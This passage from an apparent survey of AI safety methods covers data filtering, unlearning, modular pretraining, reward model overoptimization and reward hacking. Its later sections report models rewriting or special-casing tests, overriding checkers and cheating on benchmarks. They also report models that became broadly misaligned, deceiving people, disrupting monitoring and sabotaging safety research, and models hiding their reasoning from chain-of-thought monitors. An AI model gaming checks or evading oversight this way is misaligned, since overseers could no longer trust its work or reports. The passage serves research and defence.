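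The habit of testing groups separately does carry over, including groups defined by the training data. After fine-tuning on code, a developer should repeat the general safety questions in a code format. After inoculation, the tests should include the inoculation prompt, harmless prompts of a similar form and prompts with the opposite meaning. These checks need no new training labels and would have revealed most of the conditional misalignment described above.

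Training models to disagree is promising because it also doesn't require anyone to name the groups in advance. On hard questions, one model might learn to give true answers and another to give answers that graders accept. Someone still has to decide which model is right, but the disagreements show which questions to send to an expert.

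## Filtering, tracing and removing training data

The methods described so far mostly start from a finished pretrained model. A developer can also work on what the model learns from its data by filtering out hazardous text before pretraining, tracing a bad behaviour back to the examples that caused it, or removing something the model already knows. Machine learning researchers routinely filter web text for quality, but filtering for safety is harder because a few missed documents can matter and an attacker may try to restore what the developer removed.

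### Filtering documents before pretraining

The usual pipeline has five steps:

1. Screen every document with something very cheap, such as a keyword list.
2. Send the flagged documents to a stronger classifier, which scores how hazardous each one is.
3. Remove the documents that score above a threshold.
4. Pretrain on the rest, adding other text to keep the amount of training the same.
5. Test the model on the hazardous subject and on neighbouring subjects it should still know, and compare it with a model trained on unfiltered data.

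In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built such a pipeline to filter out biology text that could help someone make a weapon. A language model extracted key terms from about 24,000 documents. The screen then flagged any web document with at least two of those terms, about 8% of the pretraining data. Running the classifier on the flagged documents took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

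The team then pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters. In the main phase, they removed everything the keyword list flagged. Only the milder of their two filters used the classifier, and only for the last 50 billion of 550 billion tokens. The filtered models scored at chance when judging each answer to a biology question separately. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not appear to drop.

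Scores on WMDP, the standard multiple-choice benchmark for this knowledge, can overstate what a model knows. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, while random guessing scores 25%. They therefore dropped questions that three other models could answer from the options alone.

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, got a smaller effect at Anthropic. Their filter for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons lowered WMDP accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%. They call this a 33% reduction because the model lost a third of its lead over random guessing:

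$$\frac{33.7-30.8}{33.7-25}\approx 0.33$$

The unfiltered model was not far above chance to begin with, so the experiment says little about a model that knows the subject well.

Chen and colleagues' comparison of classifiers is more useful. They scored several on artificial documents by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged text that is really hazardous) with recall (the share of hazardous text that gets flagged). Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a written prompt scored best, at 0.96, and a much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94. But when they filtered pretraining data with the small model and used Sonnet to check its decisions, the resulting model did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained without filtering. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the artificial documents. Because classification scores can mislead, a researcher should choose between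 filters by pretraining small models on the data each one produces.

### Filtering single tokens

Lowering the threshold raises recall but removes more useful text. In Anthropic's experiments, the main loss from overly aggressive filtering was in ordinary chemistry and biology. Filtering whole documents worsens this tradeoff, because if a long gardening article contains one sentence about a disease, the filter must either keep the sentence or remove the whole article.

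Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. One version leaves the text as it is but skips medical tokens in the loss:

$$L=-\sum_t m_t\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

where $m_t$ is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other. The model still reads the medical tokens as context. A stricter version also replaces them with a placeholder.

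Token filtering preserved more biology ability than document filtering for the same drop in medical ability. In the largest models, strict token filtering made performance on medical text as poor as that of an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7000 of the compute, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. These ratios are based on the same kind of loss that the method manipulates, so exam results are a fairer check. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew.

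The labels came from a sparse autoencoder trained on a 9-billion-parameter model. Running it on the whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so Rathi and Radford used it to label a sample, then trained a much smaller classifier to imitate it. When they flipped some of the labels, even a small increase in errors made the filter much weaker. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by setting a very low threshold for removing text and training a larger model, which relearns ordinary skills from what remains. That takes more compute and lowers performance on all tasks.

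Rathi and Radford found that strict token filtering of medical text made a model easier to train to refuse medical questions, though one might expect a model that knows no medicine to be bad at recognizing them. After the same refusal training, their token-filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one and still answered ordinary questions. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think learning to refuse only requires telling familiar text from unfamiliar text, since their filtered models were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease.

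Filtering training data doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. The models O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data answered biology questions well when given a passage containing the answer. A model with a search tool could find such passages itself, although the person asking could often find them too.

### Tracing a behaviour to its examples

A developer can only filter for problems they have thought of. After an unexpected problem such as emergent misalignment, they need to know which training examples caused it. The direct method is to leave out one example, retrain the model and compare the results, but repeating this for millions of examples is impractical. An influence function estimates the effect of leaving out an example without retraining.

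Let $\hat\theta$ be the weights that minimize the average loss over $n$ examples, and let $\phi(\theta)$ be any number measured on the model, such as the log-probability of a dishonest answer. Removing example $z$ changes $\phi$ by approximately

$$\Delta\phi\approx\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla\phi(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

The gradient $\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$ is the direction that raises the loss on $z$ fastest, so the weights tend to move that way when $z$ is removed from the training data. The Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, measures how strongly the data as a whole constrain the weights. Multiplying by its inverse makes the movement large in directions where the loss is nearly flat and small where it curves sharply. $\nabla\phi$ converts the movement of the weights into a change in behaviour.

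Take a model with one parameter that predicts a taxi fare as $\theta$ times the distance. It learns from four trips of 2 km each. Three cost 2 euros, but someone has recorded the fourth as 6. With the loss $\tfrac12(\theta x-y)^2$, the best fit is $\hat\theta=1.5$, so the model predicts 15 euros for a 10 km trip. The Hessian is the average of $x^2$, which is 4. The fourth trip's gradient is $x(\hat\theta x-y)=2(3-6)=-6$, and $\nabla\phi$ is 10, so

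$$\Delta\phi\approx\tfrac14\times10\times\tfrac14\times(-6)=-3.75$$

The formula predicts a fare of 11.25 euros without the bad record, but retraining gives 10. The estimate is off because the formula is accurate only for small changes, and this one removes a quarter of the data. With one bad record among a thousand trips of the same length, it would be off by only about 0.1%.

The Hessian of a model with a billion weights has $10^{18}$ entries, so it is too large to store or invert. Practical methods approximate it, for example by treating each layer separately and replacing that layer's block of the matrix with a product of smaller matrices. The formula also assumes that training has reached a well-defined minimum, which is rarely true of neural networks.

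To check an estimate, researchers remove random parts of the training data, retrain, and correlate the predicted losses with the real ones. Older methods do badly on this test. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, do much better by avoiding the inverse Hessian. They give each example $i$ a weight $w_i$, normally 1, and differentiate through every step of training to find exactly how the final model responds to small changes in the weights. The prediction is then

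$$\hat f(w)=f(\mathbf 1)+\nabla_w f(\mathbf 1)^\top(w-\mathbf 1)$$

where $f$ is the measured output and setting $w_i=0$ removes an example. They also fix the random seed and the order of the data, so that nothing but the data can change the result.

With 1% of the data removed, MAGIC's predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the real losses of a small image classifier, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For a fine-tuned language model, Gemma-2B, the correlation was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC's predictions became less accurate as more data was removed, up to 20%, because a linear approximation gets worse further from its starting point.

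Each measured output takes about three to five times as much compute as training the model, which is feasible for a small fine-tuning run but not for pretraining. Training must also be smooth, meaning that the trained model must not change abruptly as an example's weight changes, and some standard recipes have to be modified to achieve this.

The tests of MAGIC measured how well it predicted the loss on ordinary test examples after random training examples were removed. Someone investigating an alignment failure would instead remove the highest-ranked examples, which may resemble one another and have a combined effect that differs from the sum of their individual effects. Anthropic researchers used approximate influence functions in 2023 to find training text that contributed to particular outputs, and for a similar purpose, Vetter and colleagues searched for web text that activates "persona"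 features. To confirm that the examples found this way caused the failure, a researcher has to retrain without them, and then retrain once more without an equal number of random examples for comparison. It would help to start with a failure of known origin, by hiding insecure code in ordinary fine-tuning data and checking whether the method finds it.

### Why unlearned knowledge comes back

Unlearning tries to remove knowledge from a trained model. In RMU, a well-known method, the developer fine-tunes the model to minimize roughly

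$$\lVert h(x_f)-c\,u\rVert^2+\alpha\lVert h(x_r)-h_0(x_r)\rVert^2$$

Here $h$ is the model's activation vector at a chosen layer, $h_0$ is the original model's, and $x_f$ and $x_r$ are hazardous and ordinary text. The first term pushes activations on hazardous text towards a fixed random vector $c\,u$. The second keeps activations on ordinary text close to those of the original model.

Training can lower this loss without removing the model's hazardous knowledge. A small change that diverts the activations is enough, and the weights that store the facts may stay largely intact. Fine-tuning on a little hazardous text can then make those facts accessible again.

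A model that scores low on hazardous questions after unlearning may have lost the knowledge or may only be suppressing it. To find out which, researchers fine-tune the model on a fixed amount of hazardous text and test it again, then do the same with a model that never saw the subject. If the unlearned model improves much faster, it still had the knowledge. The amount of text has to be fixed because any capable model will learn the subject eventually.

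This test can reverse a ranking. Before fine-tuning, Rathi and Radford's RMU model looked the safest because its loss on medical text was substantially higher than that of their filtered models. But the strictly token-filtered model needed 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens as the RMU model to catch up with an unfiltered model. The document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as many as the RMU model, so in that experiment ordinary filtering was barely more durable than unlearning.

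O'Brien and colleagues found a much larger advantage for document filtering. Their filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of biology text, over ten times more than the alternatives they tested. The main alternative was circuit breaking, which trains a model so that its activations on harmful text no longer resemble the original model's. Even fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles quickly undid it. But circuit breaking stopped models from using information in a passage supplied in the prompt, which filtering does not do, so the two work better together. No combination withstood both fine-tuning and such a passage at once.

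Other researchers have tried to train models to resist fine-tuning. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced a method that simulates fine-tuning attacks during training, and described it as the first to withstand the attacks tested in the paper. O'Brien and colleagues left the method out of their comparison, partly because two later studies had found that it held up poorly against fine-tuning and made models less fluent. As with jailbreak defences, success against the designers' own attacks was a poor predictor of how the method would do in later tests.

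Withstanding 10,000 steps is still not much protection in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They expect the main obstacle to be getting good training text, since WMDP's data and questions cost over $200,000 to make. That is plausible for biological weapons, but probably less so for subjects with many public tutorials.

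### Confining knowledge to modules

A vaccine laboratory may need the virology that a developer wants to keep from everyone else. Training a separate filtered model for each kind of customer would be very expensive. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, put each hazardous subject in a part of the network that the developer can switch off. Beside the main feed-forward block $E_1$ in every layer, they add a small block for each subject:

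$$h_{\text{out}}=E_1(h_{\text{in}})+\sum_{i\ge2}m_iE_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

Setting $m_i$ to 0 turns off the block for subject $i$. When the model trains on virology text, the main block and the virology block both run. Training always updates the virology block but updates the shared weights only about half the time. As a result, much of the specialist knowledge ends up in the virology block. On ordinary text the extra blocks are mostly off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.

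The team, mostly from the research company AE Studio with two members from Anthropic, trained 800-million-parameter models on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for proprietary code. One modular model did about as well as five separately filtered ones, using a fifth of the training compute. With a block switched off, it also resisted retraining about as well as a filtered model. Retraining mostly reversed the effects of the unlearning method they tried. Adding separate LoRA adapters to a filtered model worked as well as the modular model until several adapters were switched on at once.

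Modules had a clearer advantage when half of the training data had no subject labels. An unfiltered model would need 60% of its training to match the modular model's loss on the forbidden subjects, and 85% to match a filtered model's. Lower is better, because it means weaker performance on those subjects. The team thinks labelled virology makes the block specialise in virology, so unlabelled virology then mostly updates the block too, but they haven't tested this directly.

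The team tested models with up to 5 billion parameters and measured only prediction loss. They don't know whether instruction tuning or RLHF would mix the knowledge back into the shared weights. Anyone who stole the complete model would also get every module.

### Cost and access

| Method | Cost | Access needed | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Cheap classifier, but a new pretraining run | Pretraining data and pipeline | Hazardous knowledge that a classifier can recognize |
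| Tracing with MAGIC | Three to five training runs per measured output | Training data, weights and exact training procedure | Unexplained results of fine-tuning |
| Unlearning | A short fine-tuning run | Weights | Models that users can't fine-tune |
| Modular pretraining | One pretraining run of a slightly larger network | Pretraining data and pipeline | Customers who need different knowledge |

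Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that the cost of pretraining keeps most academic and nonprofit groups out of this research, while companies reveal little about what they do. OpenAI, for example, has said it filtered hazardous biosecurity text out of the data for an open-weight model. O'Brien and colleagues released the filtered and unfiltered models from *Deep Ignorance*, so a researcher with a couple of GPUs can test attacks and unlearning methods without pretraining anything. Rathi and Radford trained models of up to 521 million parameters on two GPUs.

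### Knowledge and dispositions

These methods seem better suited to hazardous knowledge than to dispositions such as dishonesty. A fact about a particular virus appears in few documents, and a model is unlikely to work it out from the rest. But lying appears in novels, court reports and advice columns, and a model that understands people can presumably produce a lie it has never read. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a similar distinction to explain why filtering works on biology but not on toxicity.

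Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, provide the best evidence for it. They pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different mixtures, gave each the same safety training, then fine-tuned it on harmless mathematics problems. The table shows how often each model then complied with harmful requests:

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
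| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text plus unsafe text rewritten with context | 33.6% |
| The same plus examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| The same plus moral education | 20.0% |

Removing the unsafe text made the results worse, perhaps because the model had never learned to recognize it. Adding explanations helped, and the rate fell to about 8% when the researchers also scattered a warning token through unsafe passages in pretraining. At each step of writing an answer, the system can then discard the candidate continuations most likely to lead to that token. When the researchers added the token only in later fine-tuning, the rate was about 30%.

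Pretraining text can therefore change dispositions, but in this experiment adding text did more than removing it. Work on text about AI fits the same pattern. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that text about AI in a model's training data can become self-fulfilling, in good or bad ways. It proposes inserting synthetic documents into the pretraining data, which improved the model's alignment before post-training and had only a marginal effect on general capabilities. This doesn't obviously require filtering the rest of the data. An Anthropic study, *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), found a harmful effect from documents that discuss reward hacking without demonstrating it.

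Given those results, deleting stories about rogue AI might reduce misalignment, and Rathi and Radford expect that filtering could help. The *Safety Pretraining* result is a reason to test this before relying on it. Removing knowledge that a misaligned model would need, such as how researchers monitor models or build traps for them, is more promising. This is closer to removing knowledge of virology than to removing a tendency to be dishonest. However, a model without this knowledge might also be less useful for safety research.

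Some harmful training data looks harmless, so filtering by content won't catch it. Anthropic's *Subliminal Learning* (2025) reports that a model can become misaligned by training on a misaligned model's reasoning, even when that reasoning looks aligned. A developer who trains on model-written data therefore also needs a record of which model wrote each example.

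## Optimizing a learned reward without exploiting its errors

Filtering changes the text that a model learns from. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own answers, and if the scoring overrates some of them, training makes those answers more common.

### From pairwise judgements to a reward

People usually find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to give each one a mark out of ten. A developer therefore collects comparisons, each with a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, and trains a reward model to predict the choices. This is normally a language model with a new last layer that outputs one number, $r(x,y)$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that people prefer one answer depends on its lead in score, so training minimizes

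$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)\big]$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. A lead of 2 points means an 88% chance of being preferred, and a tie means 50%.

Reward models are only moderately accurate. In *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023), reward models with 3 billion parameters correctly predicted which of two summaries people preferred about 71% of the time, and which of two assistant answers they preferred about 69% of the time. Some of the errors reflect disagreement among people. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reports that annotators typically agree with each other only 60% to 75% of the time.

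The developer then trains the language model, which reinforcement learning researchers call the policy, to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_0)$$

$\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_0$ is a copy of it from before this stage. The KL divergence is the average of $\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$ over the policy's answers. It starts at zero and grows as the policy produces answers that $\pi_0$ rarely would. The ideal policy gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, one extra point of reward multiplies an answer's relative odds by about 7.4.

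The penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text it initially produced, where the reward model is more likely to be right. But as Eisenstein and colleagues point out, the penalty doesn't correct the reward model's errors, and it also discourages changes that would be real improvements.

### Why more optimization can make answers worse

Measuring the damage takes a lot of human work, because someone has to judge the policy's answers again at every stage of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this by replacing people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They then optimized a policy against a proxy and checked its answers with the gold model.

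The simplest way to optimize is best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its divergence from the original model is approximately

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ describes how fast the reward rises at first and $\beta$ how quickly the gains run out. The slope, $\alpha - 2\beta d$, is zero at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, so with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$ the peak is at $d = 2$, a KL of 4:

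| Answers sampled | KL | $d$ | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| About 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 22,000 | 9.00 | 3.00 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0.00 |

Sixteen samples give 90% of the possible gain, but with 24 million samples the answers are no better than the original model's. The proxy score rises throughout, so a developer who watches only that score sees steady progress.

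The formula is an empirical fit that Gao and colleagues chose using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, but it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. For reinforcement learning, $d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$ fitted better. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement, so a safe KL limit for one method is little help in choosing one for the other.

Random error alone can't explain the decline. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, and that both quality and noise are normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores one point higher is then, on average, half a point better in true quality. The proxy exaggerates the gain, but true quality still rises. A decline requires a worse kind of error, such as one that grows as answers become less like those in the comparison data.

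### Whether the law holds for newer models

Later work confirms the general pattern better than the exact formula. Coste and colleagues reproduced the rise and fall with open models. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports a similar decline in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. Larger models may over-optimize less under such methods. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites a study in which a 6.9-billion-parameter model did so less than a 1-billion-parameter model.

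The best recent test is Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They explain the initial rise by treating the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the policy can use at most $K$ of KL, its average gain $\Delta$ satisfies, for every $t > 0$,

$$\Delta \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

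The right side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, which gives $\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2K}$. This is the square-root rise that Gao and colleagues had measured.

The amount of data sets a second limit. A set of $M$ comparisons mentions at most $2M$ answers, and the best of $2M$ normal draws is only about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log 2M}$ above average. The achievable gain therefore grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\,K\}}$$

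A developer should therefore let $K$ grow only about as fast as $\log M$. Doubling the data justifies roughly 0.7 more KL, and going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons makes $\sqrt{\log M}$ only 40% larger.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and Qwen3 proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Without label noise, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the peak reward. For the smallest proxy, however, a curve in $\log M$ fitted about equally well. They didn't re-estimate $\alpha$ and $\beta$, use human labels or train a policy, so it is unclear whether the exact law for the decline holds for current models. A researcher should measure the curve for their own reward model rather than reuse the old coefficients.

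### Using several reward models

Reward models with the same accuracy can score the answers that optimization finds very differently. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and size, starting from five pretraining runs that differed only in their random seed. Within each group of 25, accuracy on ordinary test data had a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But when two models from different pretraining runs ranked the same 16 answers, their top answers differed more than half the time.

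An ensemble exploits this disagreement. The developer trains $k$ reward models and combines their scores cautiously, either by taking the lowest or by penalizing the variance:

$$r_{\min} = \min_i r_i, \qquad r_{\text{unc}} = \bar r - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)^2$$

Suppose three reward models score one answer 3, 3 and 3, and another 5, 5 and −1. Both answers average 3, but the second gets −1 whether we take the lowest score or subtract the variance penalty (with $\lambda = 0.5$) from the average. Taking the lowest score works if at least one model doesn't overrate the bad answer, while the variance penalty works if the models' scores for it differ.

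The scores also need a common zero point. Adding 5 to every score for one prompt leaves the Bradley-Terry loss unchanged, so two reward models can predict the same preferences and still give different scores. Eisenstein and colleagues fixed this with a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

Coste and colleagues tested five-model ensembles, treating a larger model's scores as the true reward. In best-of-$n$ sampling, ensembles improved the final true reward by about 30% over a single reward model, and by about 75% with a quarter of the labels flipped. Neither cautious rule over-optimized, even with 12,500 samples. In reinforcement learning, both rules over-optimized less than a single model but still needed a KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent it entirely. A single model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

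Eisenstein and colleagues trained reward models on comparisons made by people and got less encouraging results. In best-of-$n$ summarization, answers chosen by a single reward model beat the original policy's 85.3% of the time. An ensemble whose members differed only in their fine-tuning seeds reached 87.3%, and one with different pretraining seeds reached 90%. A larger reward model trained on the same comparisons picked the winners, so it may have shared some of the smaller models' errors. In the reinforcement learning experiments, evaluation with a separate language model revealed more reward hacking than evaluation with the larger reward model.

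Every member of the ensemble shared some errors. Lists appeared in about 8% of both preferred and rejected assistant answers in the human data, but in about half of the answers after training. Summaries doubled in length when training rewarded quality. When it rewarded factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers, since a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong. Because the models shared these errors, their agreement was no evidence that they were right. Tracking simple statistics such as length and the share of answers with lists is an easy way to notice this kind of drift.

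Compute is another problem, because every ensemble member has to score every answer. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) proposes estimating uncertainty from a single reward model. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes other ways to reduce compute, including several output layers on one shared network, LoRA ensembles and averaging the models' weights. All of these start from the same pretrained model, so they lack the diversity that helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

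### Stopping early, choosing comparisons and rewarding steps

The best-known remedy is to stop training before the true reward falls. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had much the same effect as early stopping. The gold reward depended on how far the policy had moved, whatever the penalty, though they warned that this result might be specific to their settings. Both methods require knowing roughly where the true reward peaks. Outside the laboratory there is no gold model, so developers have to pay people to judge new answers during training. Developers can also use those judgements to retrain the reward model. According to the 2026 survey, repeated retraining slows over-optimization, but each round helps less than the last.

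Active learning chooses which pairs people compare, to get more information from each judgement. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) starts from the idea that near-ties are the most informative. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a comparison's information about the difference in score is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance that the first answer wins. This is 0.25 for a tie and 0.045 when one answer leads by 3 points, so a tie gives more than five times as much information.

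This assumes that the Bradley-Terry model describes people's choices. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tested several active methods on simulated control tasks with crowd-sourced human labels, and none of them beat choosing pairs at random. One possible reason is that annotators apply different standards, and the differences matter most in close cases. The experiment didn't involve language models, but any active method should still have to beat random selection.

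Developers can also reward individual steps instead of the final outcome. In mathematics, two mistakes may cancel out and give the right answer, and a model graded only on its answer would still be rewarded. A grader who checks every line would catch both mistakes. This works only if the grader can judge each line and if good steps lead to a good result.

The second assumption can fail even in a simple game. In Boat Race, an agent should complete laps of a small circuit but earns its reward for moving onto arrow tiles along the way. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave language models a text version without explaining the goal. GPT-5-mini moved back and forth over a single arrow, even after writing in its reasoning that it was oscillating, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps.

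Çağatan and Zhao then used reinforcement learning to train models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters in several such games. The training widened the gap between the reward the models received and a hidden score for the intended behaviour. Identifying more precisely which moves led to the reward didn't help, because the models settled on a high-reward strategy before they had tried the safe one. This is only indirect evidence about grading the steps of a written argument, since the researchers changed how training assigned credit, not who judged the steps.

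### What passing a test leaves out

For code and mathematics, the developer can replace the reward model with an automatic check, known as a verifiable reward. Software tests, for example, don't give higher scores for confident prose or long answers, so they avoid many of the errors described above. But a program can pass the tests and still be wrong on inputs nobody tested. The model may also tamper with the tests, and the tests don't check whether it describes its work honestly.

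*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied two such loopholes in a set of programming problems. In one, the prompt said that a function called run_tests() would check the solution but didn't supply the function, so the model could write an easy version itself. In the other, the prompt showed the example tests. One model, asked to count the ways of colouring a grid, returned the expected answers for three grid sizes and zero for all others.

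Current models do this in much harder settings. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, collects several measurements. METR, which evaluates AI models, found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at an early version of one coding benchmark. The software company Cursor had another model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a different benchmark. The reviewing model classified 63% of the successful attempts as cases where Opus 4.8 had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out.

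Asking a model not to cheat may be ineffective. In a METR test from 2025, a model cheated in 80% of attempts with the original prompt and in 95% when told to use only methods the task's designer likely intended. Making environments harder to cheat in helps more. The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models cheat more. Rogero cites two studies in which they mostly did, with exceptions for one developer's models in each, and a third that found the opposite.

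### When cheating spreads

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and co-authors at Anthropic reported that models which learned to hack the company's production training environments became misaligned more broadly. According to Rogero, these models were more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. RLHF then removed the bad behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks, so a developer who tested only ordinary chat would have thought the problem was solved.

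This is also emergent misalignment, but its cause is more worrying. In the insecure-code experiments, researchers chose the flawed examples, while here the model produced them and the reward system scored them highly. Inoculation prompting, here telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable, reduced the spread of misalignment from hacking to other behavior.

Others have reproduced parts of this result. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), of UK AISI, report some of the effect outside Anthropic's systems in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Outside researchers can start from their published code and model checkpoints. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models that learned to override the checker in a number game then took a different shortcut on ordinary programming problems, writing answers that fitted only the visible tests. Between 5%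 and 40% of the solutions that passed those tests looked like exploits.

Reward hacking doesn't always spread. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes an environment with about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit, in which reinforcement learning produced less hacking than expected. In its fine-tuning experiments, GPT-OSS models generalized from one hack to others much more readily than Qwen 3 models. In *Countdown-Code*, however, Qwen3-8B's hacking rate on the ordinary programming problems rose from 0.03 to 0.17 during reinforcement learning. That model had already been fine-tuned on synthetic examples, which may explain part of the difference. A null result from one family of models is therefore weak evidence about another.

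### Predicting when hacking starts

Deng and colleagues recorded 325 training runs with Qwen3 models of 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. They defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the model's attempts were hacks. A model that hacked more often before training didn't necessarily reach onset sooner. The timing of onset also depended on the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of attempts per problem, and it varied between runs with identical settings.

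The training algorithm helps explain why. It compares each attempt's reward with the others on the same problem:

$$a = \frac{q - \mu}{s}$$

where $q$ is the attempt's reward, and $\mu$ and $s$ are the group's mean and standard deviation. If a hack is the only success among 16 otherwise equal attempts, its advantage is 3.9. If seven honest solutions also succeed, it is only 1. A rare hack therefore gets its strongest push on problems the model can't yet solve. This fits Deng and colleagues' finding that putting easy problems first brought hacking on sooner than many other orders, perhaps because the hard problems then came together at the end. More attempts per problem also make a rare hack easier to find: if one attempt in 1,000 is a hack, a group of 16 contains one 1.6% of the time and a group of 64 contains one 6.2% of the time.

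Their simulator, SimHack, tracks three probabilities for each problem: a correct answer, a hack and anything else. At every step it draws attempts and shifts the probabilities, using effects learned from earlier runs. A hack on one problem can raise the chance of hacking on others. After fitting SimHack to ten runs of the small model, the researchers predicted the median onset of hacking for the larger one with an average error of 11.3%. Forecasting from five real runs of the larger model gave an error of 23.5%. They also used SimHack to choose problem orders that delayed onset by 97% on average, with a slightly higher number of correct solutions before onset.

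That is a good result for a method that takes little compute, but the simulator needs a detector for the hack and earlier runs on the same problems, so it can't reveal a loophole nobody has noticed.

Other studies look for early signs of reward hacking during training. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) introduces PRIME, a score based on a fixed set of answers that pass the flawed reward but fail the true one. The current hacking rate can be a misleading guide to later hacking. Checkpoints that hacked less than 5% of the time but had a high PRIME score hacked 37% of the time 20 steps later, while checkpoints that already hacked 15% to 30% of the time but had a low score reached only 25%.

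The type of flaw also affects when hacking starts. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes experiments with biases planted in a grader that scores answers against written criteria. Models exploited biases toward a certain tone or certain words early in training, and learned to praise their own answers later. Hacking can also start after training, within a single long session. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played ten games of Wordle in a row with a hidden way to see the solution. They often needed several games to find it, and were much more likely to use it again after using it once.

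Adding any such warning sign to the reward as a penalty is risky. Rogero explains that when developers train against a monitor that reads a model's chain of thought, the model can learn to hide its reasoning and keep hacking the reward. It is safer to keep the monitor out of the reward and use it to decide when to stop training and repair the environment.

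## Measuring rare and hidden failures

Researchers judge every method described so far by comparing scores, and each score comes from a limited sample of prompts. Standard statistics show how much of a difference in scores could be due to chance. They help less when a failure is too rare to appear in the test, or when a model behaves well because it detects that it is being tested.

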